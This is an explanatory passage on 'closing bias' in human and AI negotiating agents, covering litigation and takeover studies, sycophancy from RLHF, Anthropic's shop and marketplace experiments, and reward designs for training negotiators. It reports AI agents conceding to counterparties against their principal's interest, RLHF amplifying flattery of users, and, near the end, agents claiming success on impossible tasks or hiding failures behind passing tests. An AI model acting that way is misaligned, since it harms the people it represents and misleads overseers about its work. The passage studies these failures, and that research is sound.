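The best-known evidence that litigants make the opposite mistake comes from *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008). The paper covers 2,054 cases in which both sides made settlement proposals, rejected the other side's, and went on to arbitration or trial. It counts a decision as an error if the party did no better than it would have by accepting. According to the mediator Jeff Trueman's summary, plaintiffs were wrong almost 60 per cent of the time, at a cost of about $40,000 per error, while defendants were wrong in about 25 per cent of cases, at about $1.1 million per error. *Making the right decision at mediation* (Gage, 2009) puts the plaintiffs' rate slightly higher, at more than 60 per cent.

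A plaintiff can be right to refuse an offer and still end up worse off, so this finding doesn't prove that plaintiffs should settle more often. Suppose a plaintiff refuses $60,000 for a 40 per cent chance of winning $300,000. The gamble is worth $120,000 on average, twice the offer, but 60 per cent of the plaintiffs who take it will end up with nothing, and Kiser and colleagues would count each of their refusals as an error.

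The sizes of the errors also suggest that these plaintiffs, as a group, gained from refusing to settle, before the cost of the trials. Plaintiffs made mistakes in roughly 60% of cases and lost about $40,000 each time, or about $24,000 per case averaged over all cases. Defendants made mistakes in roughly 25% of cases, and the plaintiffs then won about $1.1 million more than the defendants could have settled for, or about $275,000 per case. But a few enormous awards may account for most of the gain, and an injured person who needs the $40,000 for medical bills may reasonably want to avoid a gamble that would suit a lawyer with a hundred cases.

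Trueman adds that some lawyers whose decisions count as bad by this test would take the same cases to trial again, because they do not define success purely in money. The sample also leaves out every case in which someone accepted an offer, so it can't be used to measure how often lawyers talked clients into settlements that were too low. Lawyers could easily make that mistake in some cases and wrongly go to trial in others.

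### Banks that are paid if the takeover goes through

Takeover advisers come closest to the agent with a $30 bonus. A company that wants to buy another usually hires an investment bank to advise it, and much of the bank's fee may depend on the purchase going through. If that fee is a percentage of the price, the bank also earns more when its client pays more, so its incentives are worse than those of an estate agent, who gains a little when the seller gets a higher price.

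In *Investment Bank Market Share, Contingent Fee Payments, and the Performance of Acquiring Firms*, Rau (2000) examined American takeovers from the 1980s and early 1990s to find out what helped banks win business. Banks had larger market shares if they charged more in contingent fees and had completed a higher percentage of their past deals. The later performance of the companies they had advised made no difference to their market share. In tender offers, where the buyer makes its offer directly to the target's shareholders, acquirers did worse after the purchase when their bank's contingent fees were higher.

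The last result is what closing bias would produce, but Rau did not assign fees at random. Executives determined to make a purchase may both agree to a large completion fee and overpay, in which case the fee would not have caused the bad deal. Those executives are also agents, acting for shareholders whose money is at stake, and a manager who wants to run a bigger company may be delighted with an adviser who always closes.

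Rau's data on market share suggest that clients rewarded banks for completing deals rather than leaving those with a record of bad ones, so the risk of losing clients may not have kept the banks' eagerness in check. Clients can see at once whether a deal was completed, but it can take years to find out whether the purchase was wise, and nobody observes what would have happened without it.

### Wanting agreement without being paid for it

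People also accept bad deals when nobody pays them to agree. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues, 2016) reports that participants chose a worse option more often when it was called "Agreement" than when it was called "Option A", and avoided a better option more often when it was called "Impasse" than when it was called "Option B". The aversion to impasse was the stronger effect. In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion of people agreed to terms worse than their BATNA.

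The label experiment is persuasive because it holds the payoffs fixed, so the terms can't be what makes "Agreement" attractive. The face-to-face result is closer to real bargaining but easier to explain in other ways. Participants in a negotiation exercise may assume that the organisers made sure a solution exists, and so keep looking for one when people with real money at stake would have stopped.

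In *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson, 2014), people negotiated alone or in teams when no deal could leave both sides better off than walking away. Impasse was therefore the right result, and teams were more likely to reach it than people negotiating alone. A teammate may notice that the terms no longer make sense, or make it less embarrassing to leave. But teams would also have reached more impasses in this setting if they simply found it harder to agree on anything.

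Using an agent can prevent a deal. *The Effect of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (Bazerman, Neale and colleagues, 1992) and *Bargaining through Agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) both found that negotiations were more likely to fail when people bargained through agents than when they bargained directly. A principal can cause this by giving an agent tough orders, as in the strategic delegation described earlier. The agent's fee can also narrow or eliminate the range of prices that both sides would accept. If the car owner could get $11,400 by selling the car herself, an agent who takes 5 per cent of the price has to sell it for $12,000 to match that. With a buyer who will pay up to $12,400, the bargaining range shrinks from $1,000 to $400.

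The stakes in these exercises were small, and an experienced estate agent may behave differently from someone in a laboratory. Still, the results suggest that adding an agent does not always lead to more deals.

### What changes when the agent is software

Estate agents and lawyers are under pressure to close early mostly because holding out takes up their time. An AI agent has no rent to pay or other clients to neglect, so it saves almost nothing by stopping. Under an estate agent's contract it would probably hold out too long, as the earlier commission calculation showed. So even if the 3.7 per cent premium in Chicago were entirely due to early closing, it would not be a good guide to what an AI agent will do with the owner's car. If an AI agent does close too early, the cause has to be its training, its instructions or the firm that operates it.

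An operator can unintentionally put an AI agent under the same pressure to settle quickly that an estate agent faces. The operator pays for the computing behind every message, and may limit the agent to five rounds of offers or tell it to finish within the hour. These pressures have nothing to do with the principal's interests. If the operator also earns a fee on each completed deal, its position starts to resemble that of Rau's banks. A training score that gives one point per agreement is closer to the banks' fee than to a commission or a contingency fee, because it does not vary with the terms.

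An AI agent may also not need the client's consent to each deal. Levitt and Syverson's agents had to persuade an owner to accept a low price, and the lawyer in the example needed his client's agreement, at least formally. An AI agent with authority to accept offers doesn't have to persuade anyone. If it can only recommend a deal, the problem of information returns, because an owner who asks the agent what her car is worth, and then whether to take $11,000, relies on it for both the estimate and the advice.

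The benefit of teams may not carry over to AI negotiators. A second person brings different habits and can disagree, but a second copy of the same model has had the same training and may accept the same bad offer for the same reasons.

The preference for agreement that Tuncel and colleagues measured is harder to dismiss for AI agents than the effects of commission, because it did not depend on rent, effort or a fee. The low cost of an AI agent's time therefore does not rule it out. Language models learned to negotiate from text written by people who often dislike an impasse, so they may favour agreement too, even without an evident incentive.

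## What models learn from human dialogue and from users' approval

In two of the three training stages described earlier, a model first learns to imitate human writing, and developers then adjust it towards the answers people prefer. Neither stage explicitly rewards closing a deal, but either could produce closing bias.

### Learning to bargain by imitation

In imitation training, developers show the model human conversations and score it on how much probability it gives to the words a person actually wrote next. The price the person got doesn't affect the score, so if the people in the conversations settled too early, the model will learn to do the same.

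*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of this at Facebook AI Research. The researchers asked pairs of online workers to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each worker had private values for the items, and the whole collection was always worth 10 points to each of them. After ten turns the pair could give up, which left both with zero. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations, about 80 per cent of which ended in agreement, and trained a small neural network to predict them word by word.

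The network wrote fluent English but was "overly willing to compromise". When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 6.2 points to the person's 7.6. Its mistakes were accepting too few points. It could not accept a deal worse than no agreement, because no item had a negative value and failure scored zero.

It also did worse than the kind of people it was copying, so their habits can't be the whole explanation. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one. Suppose that people in some position accept 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise choose evenly among twelve different counteroffers. Each counteroffer then has a probability of only 5 per cent, and a program that always picks the likeliest reply will accept every time. The researchers used a milder setting, which in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them. Applied to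 whole replies, it would raise the chance of accepting from 40 to 84 per cent:

0.4² / (0.4² + 12 × 0.05²) = 0.16 / 0.19 = 0.84

Their network chose one word at a time, so the real effect would have differed. But the example shows how an agent could accept far more often than the people it learned from, even though nobody rewarded it for closing deals.

The workers' pay may have added to the problem. They received 15 cents per conversation and a 5-cent bonus only for a maximum score, so they had little reason to spend time on a slightly better result.

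The researchers then tried two ways of making the network optimise for points. In the first, it practised against a fixed copy of the imitation network, and they trained it to be more likely to write the kinds of messages it had written in high-scoring negotiations. The second added a planning step, in which the network simulated how the conversation might continue after each of several possible replies and chose the most promising one. The table gives the results against people, counting failed negotiations as zero in the last two columns.

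| Network | Deal rate | Its points per deal | Its points overall | The person's points overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Trained on the score | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Imitation with planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Trained on the score, with planning | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The network with both changes got much better deals but failed to close so many that its overall average was slightly lower than the imitation network's. It still outscored its human partners, averaging 8.0 points per deal to their 7.1. A principal would have done best with the network that imitated people and planned ahead.

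Some of these failures come from the practice partner. Against the imitation network, the toughest version reached a deal 94.4 per cent of the time and averaged 8.3 points, often by repeating the same demand until its partner gave in. People who faced this tactic often preferred to walk away with nothing. An agent that practises only against a partner with closing bias has little chance to learn when other negotiators will walk away.

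The 2017 network was tiny by today's standards, and imitation doesn't always teach a model to settle. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), imitation made an agent selective about deals, and later reinforcement learning introduced the bias towards closing. The effect of imitation presumably depends on whose bargaining the model copies. Small language models with no special training in negotiation can still settle very readily. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes one that accepted the full asking price of $275 despite having a target of $209. Such a model may have learned this from human text, later training in how to answer users, or both.

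### Learning to please

In approval training, developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This could produce closing bias if raters prefer agreeable answers for reasons unrelated to how well the answers serve them.

Researchers have studied this mostly through sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when approval training makes it worse. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method.) If an answer y had probability π₀(y) before training, its probability afterwards is proportional to

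π₀(y) × e^(β × r(y))

where r(y) is its score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

If raters choose an agreeable answer over a firm one 60 per cent of the time, the standard scoring method puts the gap between the two scores at log(0.6/0.4). Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.5 to the power of β, where β is how strongly training weights the scores. A model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before training would agree 39 per cent of the time afterwards if β is 1. If β is 5, it would agree 76 per cent of the time, so a mild preference among raters would become a strong tendency in the model. If the raters had preferred the firm answer by the same margin, the same training would have made the model firmer.

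Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often agreeing with the user scores higher in practice. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer and used public reward models to score replies that agreed and replies that corrected the user. Replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

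Users seem to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A later statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal.

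However, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a modest preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and the model ought to agree. This weakens the claim that raters teach models to flatter them. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that if a collection is full of correct claims, raters could have good reason to prefer agreement, and a model trained on their ratings could still learn to agree in general. The same could happen with ratings of negotiations. If most of the deals that raters see are good, they will be right to approve of them, but the model may still learn to prefer any deal to none.

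### From flattery to concessions

Sycophancy may begin before preference training. After a model has learned from general text, developers usually have it imitate example answers to users' requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models at every stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning, each model had at least 92 per cent of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This suggests that much of the sycophancy comes from imitation, although the models were imitating answers chosen by developers, not people haggling.

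The closest test to bargaining comes from Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families and replied to each answer, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models trained only on general text mostly kept their correct answers. Versions with later training gave them up more often, and the released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been least sure of. In one family, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning and then weakened with preference training, while in another it grew at every stage.

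A car buyer who says "that's too much" is also objecting without giving a reason, so a model that abandons a correct answer under this pressure might abandon a good price as well. But the person objecting in the quiz is the user the model serves, whereas in a negotiation it is the other party. A model that had learned only to please the person it represents might hold firm because that person had told it to. Sycophancy leads to closing bias only if the model also defers to others who write to it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) names sycophancy as a "candidate" explanation for the early concessions it reports, but does not test that explanation.

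A direct test would have the same model bargain before and after preference training, with the same limits and opponents. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), compares 120 pairs of models, each pair with one version that had later training and one that did not, but the models predicted people's choices in bargaining and other games rather than bargaining themselves. The versions without later training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Later training therefore changes a model's predictions of what people will do in a negotiation, but the study does not show whether the model would accept a worse price. Most of the trained versions had been through both fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. None of these studies shows that preference training causes concessions in bargaining.

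### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* provides more direct evidence that a model can defer to the other party at its principal's expense. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, to have its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it through the company's chat system.

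Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let many others use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, and sometimes charged less than it paid. If it quoted such a price before buying the cube, the sale was a below-limit deal, because the shop would have done better to refuse the order. One employee questioned a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff when 99 per cent of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius praised the point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

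Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests". Here the customers made the requests, and the shop's owner took no part in the conversation. But eagerness to close doesn't explain all of the model's mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, which looks more like poor business sense than a wish to please.

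A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes how the shop did with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. This supports the earlier doubt about whether a second copy of a model can do what a human teammate does.

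It is hard to tell which change helped most. Anthropic had not trained a model specifically to run a shop, so the improvement came from some mix of newer models, better information, stricter procedures and clearer instructions. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, whom Anthropic let test the shop, still found ways to get things for free. Anthropic still suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That is plausible, but a proper test would compare the same model with and without that training in the same shop.

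### What the principal cannot see

Users' approval could in principle correct closing bias if users marked an agent down whenever it accepted too little. But they see only the deal their agent made, not whether it could have made a better one or should have refused.

The car owner who receives one bid a week has a limit of $11,400, so her agent should refuse four bids out of five. Suppose she rates the agent after every bid, with a thumbs-up if the car has sold and a thumbs-down if it hasn't. An agent that follows her limit will get a thumbs-up 20 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an agent with a limit of $10,800, even though the lower limit leaves her $150 worse off on average. Developers who trained an agent on these ratings would be giving it a completion reward without meaning to.

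A more careful owner who had worked out her $11,400 limit beforehand would notice that $11,000 is below it. But without knowing the buyer's limit, she still couldn't tell whether the buyer would have paid more. She also couldn't tell on the day whether refusing an offer was right, because she wouldn't yet know what the next buyer would offer. Developers could instead show both sides' limits to hired raters, but only in invented negotiations.

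*Project Deal*, a marketplace that Anthropic ran among its employees in December 2025 and reported on in April 2026, gives some idea of how little people notice. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the employees later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

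Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and nobody knew which until the end. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

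Participants did better with Opus than with Haiku. In the mixed markets, those with Opus completed about two more deals each. Items that sold through Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other fetched $3.64 more on average with Opus. In an analysis of all four markets that also accounted for the buyer's model, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. Opus sold one lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35.

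Haiku was probably a weaker negotiator in general, and this gap is not evidence that it had more closing bias. It got worse prices but also made fewer deals, and an agent that was simply more eager to close should have made more. Closing bias may or may not have contributed to its weakness.

The participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Averages near the middle could hide unfair deals in both directions, but participants also weren't significantly more satisfied with individual deals when Opus represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people had seen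 their results from all four markets before answering, so they had far more to compare than an ordinary principal would. Their approval ratings would have given developers little reason to prefer the better negotiator.

Telling an agent to be tough didn't reliably help either. Some participants asked for a friendly approach, while one told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or the price buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for that. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

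*Project Deal* was a pilot in which volunteers from one company traded with colleagues, using $100 each from their employer. It also did not test whether agents accepted deals worse than their principals' limits. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. If he had little use for a second one, he might have been better off with no deal, but checking whether the price was fair would not have shown this.

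## What reinforcement learning teaches when no deal scores zero

In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, developers can score a model on the results of its practice negotiations. Unlike a thumbs-up from a user, this score can measure exactly what the principal gains. But developers must also score negotiations that end without a deal, and they often choose zero. Whether this produces closing bias depends on how they score deals and which negotiations the model practises.

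### From a negotiation to a training episode

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to haggle over products from an Amazon price dataset. Each practice negotiation, or episode, gives the buyer a private budget and the seller a private cost. The two sides take turns, and in each turn the model writes hidden reasoning, a message to the other side and a formal action, such as an offer, an acceptance or a decision to quit. The formal action lets a program distinguish a binding offer from a casual mention of a price. The program calculates a score only after the episode ends, which happens when someone accepts or quits, or when the turns run out.

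A single score at the end doesn't show which messages helped. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, deals with this by having the model play the same episode several times. It then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the model plays each episode eight times. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Similarly, if a sensible refusal and a bad deal both score zero, the model doesn't learn from that episode to prefer the refusal to the bad deal.

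### Three scores for the same sale

Suppose a developer is training the car owner's agent. The owner's walk-away value is $11,400, and the buyer makes a final offer that the agent must accept or refuse. The table compares three ways to score the result, with surplus in thousands of dollars.

| Result | 1 for any deal | Surplus plus a completion reward of 1 | Surplus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
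| Sale at $10,000 | 1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Sale at $11,000 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Sale at $11,800 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Sale at $12,200 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

With one point for any deal, the agent does best by accepting every offer, however low. With the completion reward, a sale at price p scores

(p − 11,400) / 1,000 + 1

which is above zero whenever p is above $10,400. The agent then does best by accepting losses of up to $1,000. Only surplus alone puts its limit at $11,400, where the owner wants it.

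The completion reward also encourages the agent to accept low prices, as the $30 bonus did. An agent that can accept $11,800 or ask for $12,200 now risks 1.4 points to get 1.8, so it maximises its expected reward by asking only if the chance of success is above 78 per cent. The owner would want it to ask if the chance is above 50 per cent. If every deal earned one point regardless of price, the agent would maximise its reward by never asking.

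The harm a completion reward does depends on the units used for surplus. If the developer measures surplus in dollars, a reward of 1 moves the agent's limit by only $1. But researchers often measure surplus as a share of the bargaining range, so that the best possible deal scores 1. A completion reward of 1 is then worth as much as the entire range, which is $1,000 if the buyer's limit is $12,400.

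A penalty for failing to agree has the same effect as a reward for agreeing, since only the difference between the two outcomes affects the choice. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers with such a penalty. A deal scored between 0 for the seller's worst possible contract and 1 for its best, while no deal scored −0.3. They point out that this leaves the seller with no outside option, because even the worst contract scores higher than walking away.

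### When zero is the right score for no deal

Zero is the correct score for a refusal if deals are scored by their gain over walking away. If w is the owner's walk-away value, a deal at price p then scores p − w, and the agent prefers it to a refusal exactly when p is above w. Scoring the deal as p and the refusal as w would lead to the same choice.

This works only if the developer uses the owner's actual walk-away value, keeps the negative scores for deals below that limit, and adds no separate reward for closing or penalty for failing to close. If the developer rounds negative scores up to zero, a sale at $11,000 scores the same as a refusal. The agent then has no incentive to refuse, and it may accept the sale if it already tends to agree.

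Even when zero is the right score for no deal, scoring surplus as a share of the bargaining range can encourage an agent to accept low offers. Suppose the buyer offers $11,600, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $11,700 or $12,400. If the agent asks for $11,900, a buyer with the lower limit will leave and one with the higher limit will agree. Accepting $11,600 gains the owner $200. Asking for $11,900 gains her $500 half the time, or $250 on average, so she would want the agent to ask.

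An agent scored on its share of the range should accept instead. The $200 gain is two-thirds of the range if the buyer's limit is $11,700 and one-fifth if it is $12,400, which averages 0.43. Asking for more scores 0.5 half the time and zero otherwise, which averages 0.25. The score gives extra weight to narrow ranges, where a firm agent is most likely to lose the deal. Researchers have good reason to put cheap and expensive products on one scale, but dividing the gain by the list price would do this without giving narrow ranges extra weight.

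### Practice in which the last offer is always good

Even with a correct score, training won't teach a model to reject bad final offers if it never receives one in practice. Suppose every practice buyer's final offer is above $11,400. One agent follows the rule "accept the last offer", and another follows the rule "accept the last offer only if it beats walking away". Both make the same choice and get the same score in every episode, so training can't favour either rule. If a real buyer then makes a final offer of $11,000, the first agent accepts it, which costs the owner $400, while the second walks away.

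This argument requires more than a bargaining range in every episode. A buyer with a limit of $12,400 might still refuse to go above $11,000, and the two rules would then score differently even though a good deal was possible. A model could therefore learn when to refuse even if every episode has a bargaining range, provided that some opponents bargain hard enough.

The tie also doesn't mean that the model will learn the worse rule. Its instructions usually state the limit, and it may already compare offers with that limit when this training begins. But in these episodes, leaving always scores worse than accepting the last offer. Each time the model leaves, training makes it less likely to leave again, and this effect could carry over to negotiations where leaving is right.

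Adding a few bad offers to training may not help much. If one episode in a hundred ends with an offer of $11,000, always accepting the last offer lowers the average score by only 0.004 points, where a point is $1,000 of surplus. The model also has to refuse bad offers occasionally to learn that refusing them scores better. If it refuses them only 2 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts at an episode that calls for a refusal has only about a 15 per cent chance of including one.

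Researchers often design negotiations in which agreement is always possible or always preferable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained and tested their agents only on episodes that had a bargaining range, and failing to reach a deal scored zero. Their scoring correctly keeps losses negative, so the weakness is in the choice of episodes.

An earlier example is *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested models such as GPT-4 in negotiations over subjects like the terms of a rental agreement. Each side had a private table of payoffs and at most ten rounds. Failing to agree on even one issue meant a total payoff of zero. Even so, when GPT-4 negotiated with a copy of itself, the two sides settled on matching terms in only 28 per cent of games.

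*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) applies the same convention when training models for a different kind of negotiation, in which they discuss a question that their assigned characters disagree on. Another language model scores the final answer from 0 to 5, and a discussion that reaches no agreement by the turn limit scores 0. Failing to agree can therefore never score better than agreeing, however poor the agreement.

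The convention is not universal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) includes episodes in which the right result is no deal, and its simulated opponent can leave from about halfway through the rounds. The opponent becomes more likely to leave if the agent keeps proposing prices beyond the opponent's limit.

All of these are research environments, and several were built only for testing. They are evidence of how researchers tend to design negotiations, but not of how companies trained the models people now use.

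### What trained negotiators learned

In about 35 per cent of the episodes in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, no price was acceptable to both sides. These episodes could have taught a model when to walk away, since it could quit at any time. But the surplus part of the score was zero whether a seller walked away or sold below its limit. The rest of the score, up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points, rewarded correctly formatted actions and consistent offers, and a seller could earn all of those points while selling below its limit.

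The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, and tested them on 400 negotiations with no bargaining range. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the smaller model made a deal in 4 per cent of these before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rates were 4, 0.25 and 6.5 per cent, so reinforcement learning raised the number of bad deals from one to 26. The larger model, trained with the same score, never exceeded 0.25 per cent as a seller at any stage.

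The researchers conclude that scoring good refusals and bad deals equally biased reinforcement learning towards closing. The smaller model's bad deals fit this explanation. When a bargaining range existed, however, closing more often could benefit the principal. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 49 per cent of possible deals after imitation and 99 per cent after reinforcement learning. After imitation, the sellers took between 51 and 68 per cent of the surplus in the deals they closed, depending on the price of the item. Even at the top of that range, the larger model would have captured only about 34 per cent of the surplus across all negotiations, because it missed half of the deals. After reinforcement learning, it took 40 per cent of the surplus per deal and nearly 40 per cent overall, so its principal would have done better.

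The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to explain. After imitation, it closed about 70 per cent of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and took 41 per cent of the surplus in each, or about 28 per cent overall. After reinforcement learning, it took 20 per cent per deal, so it would have captured less overall even if it had closed every one. Its earlier behaviour would have earned more on the surplus part of the score, so the zero for walking away can't fully explain the decline. The points for format and consistency may have contributed, since a short negotiation offers fewer chances to lose them, or this pilot study may have trained the model poorly.

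Liu and colleagues also gave zero for no deal, but they kept losses negative. Their buyer's score for a completed purchase was

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

limited to values between −1 and 1. The seller could never go below cost. If the cost was above the budget, any purchase therefore scored −1, and quitting was better by a full point. Offering more than the budget also ended the episode with −1, even if the seller had not accepted.

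The table gives the results of training a 30-billion-parameter model as the buyer, on products it had not practised with.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Deal rate when a bargaining range existed | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals | 24% | 84% |
| Rate of offers above the budget | 10.35% | 0.10% |

The model became better at closing deals and much better at bargaining, although it was not rewarded for agreement itself. Early in training, its opening offers were so low that its deal rate fell, and the rate recovered only after the model moderated them. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had not trained against, the model closed 75 per cent of possible deals, compared with 91 per cent when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. But its average score was more than twice as high, at 0.41 compared with 0.18,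 so deal rate alone would have ranked the weaker buyer first.

These results support the reply that scoring no deal as zero can be harmless. They don't prove that negative scores for below-limit deals caused the different outcomes, because the models, opponents and earlier training also differed between the two studies. A proper test would train the same model twice and change only the score for below-limit deals.

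Much of the same team later trained a seller to talk to several buyers at once, with too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Here, giving up on one buyer can help the seller within the same episode by leaving more messages for the others. Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose models tended to fixate on the highest early bid instead of finding out which buyers could pay more. They attribute this to training for politeness and cooperation, but comparing models in a marketplace can't establish the cause.

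A penalty for failure does not always lead to worse terms either. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model as sellers of contracts with seven to ten terms. The 12-billion-parameter version closed every negotiation before training and 99.8 per cent afterwards, while its average value per deal rose from 0.525 to 0.590 on the scale from worst to best contract. The smallest version closed slightly fewer negotiations after training, 90.9 per cent instead of 93.9 per cent, but gained more from each deal. The score rewarded every improvement in the terms, and the buyers nearly always agreed eventually, so asking for more carried little risk. No contract in this experiment was worse than no deal, so the experiment could not test whether the sellers would have refused such a contract.

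Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training could even make an agent miss more deals. They used two versions of reinforcement learning to train a seller on its own surplus against a fixed, untrained buyer. Every negotiation had a price that would have suited both sides, but in the setting the seller had trained for, its deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with the first version and 28 with the second, as it held out for higher prices. With the second version, the average price in completed deals was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

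### Agents that learn to finish the job

Most AI agents do many things besides bargaining, and an agent rewarded for completing tasks might treat an unfinished purchase as a failure. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) describe a way to train conversational agents from real interactions. In one version of the problem, the agent gets a reward only when an outcome such as a purchase occurs. The researchers, most of them at Meta, suggest tracking measures such as the number of purchases when testing a new version of the agent.

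That could be reasonable for a shop's assistant that sells at fixed prices, but for an agent that represents the customer it would be a completion reward. The method also discounts later rewards, which adds some pressure to close early. With a discount of 5 per cent per turn, a purchase now scores 1 and the same purchase two turns later scores about 0.90, even if the customer would have been happy to wait for a better price.

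Tests with impossible tasks give some idea of how agents behave when they should stop. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a study of agents that set up software, points out that an agent that reports success on a task with no valid solution must have taken a shortcut.

According to the same study, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), an agent can hide a failure behind passing tests, leaving errors that nobody notices.

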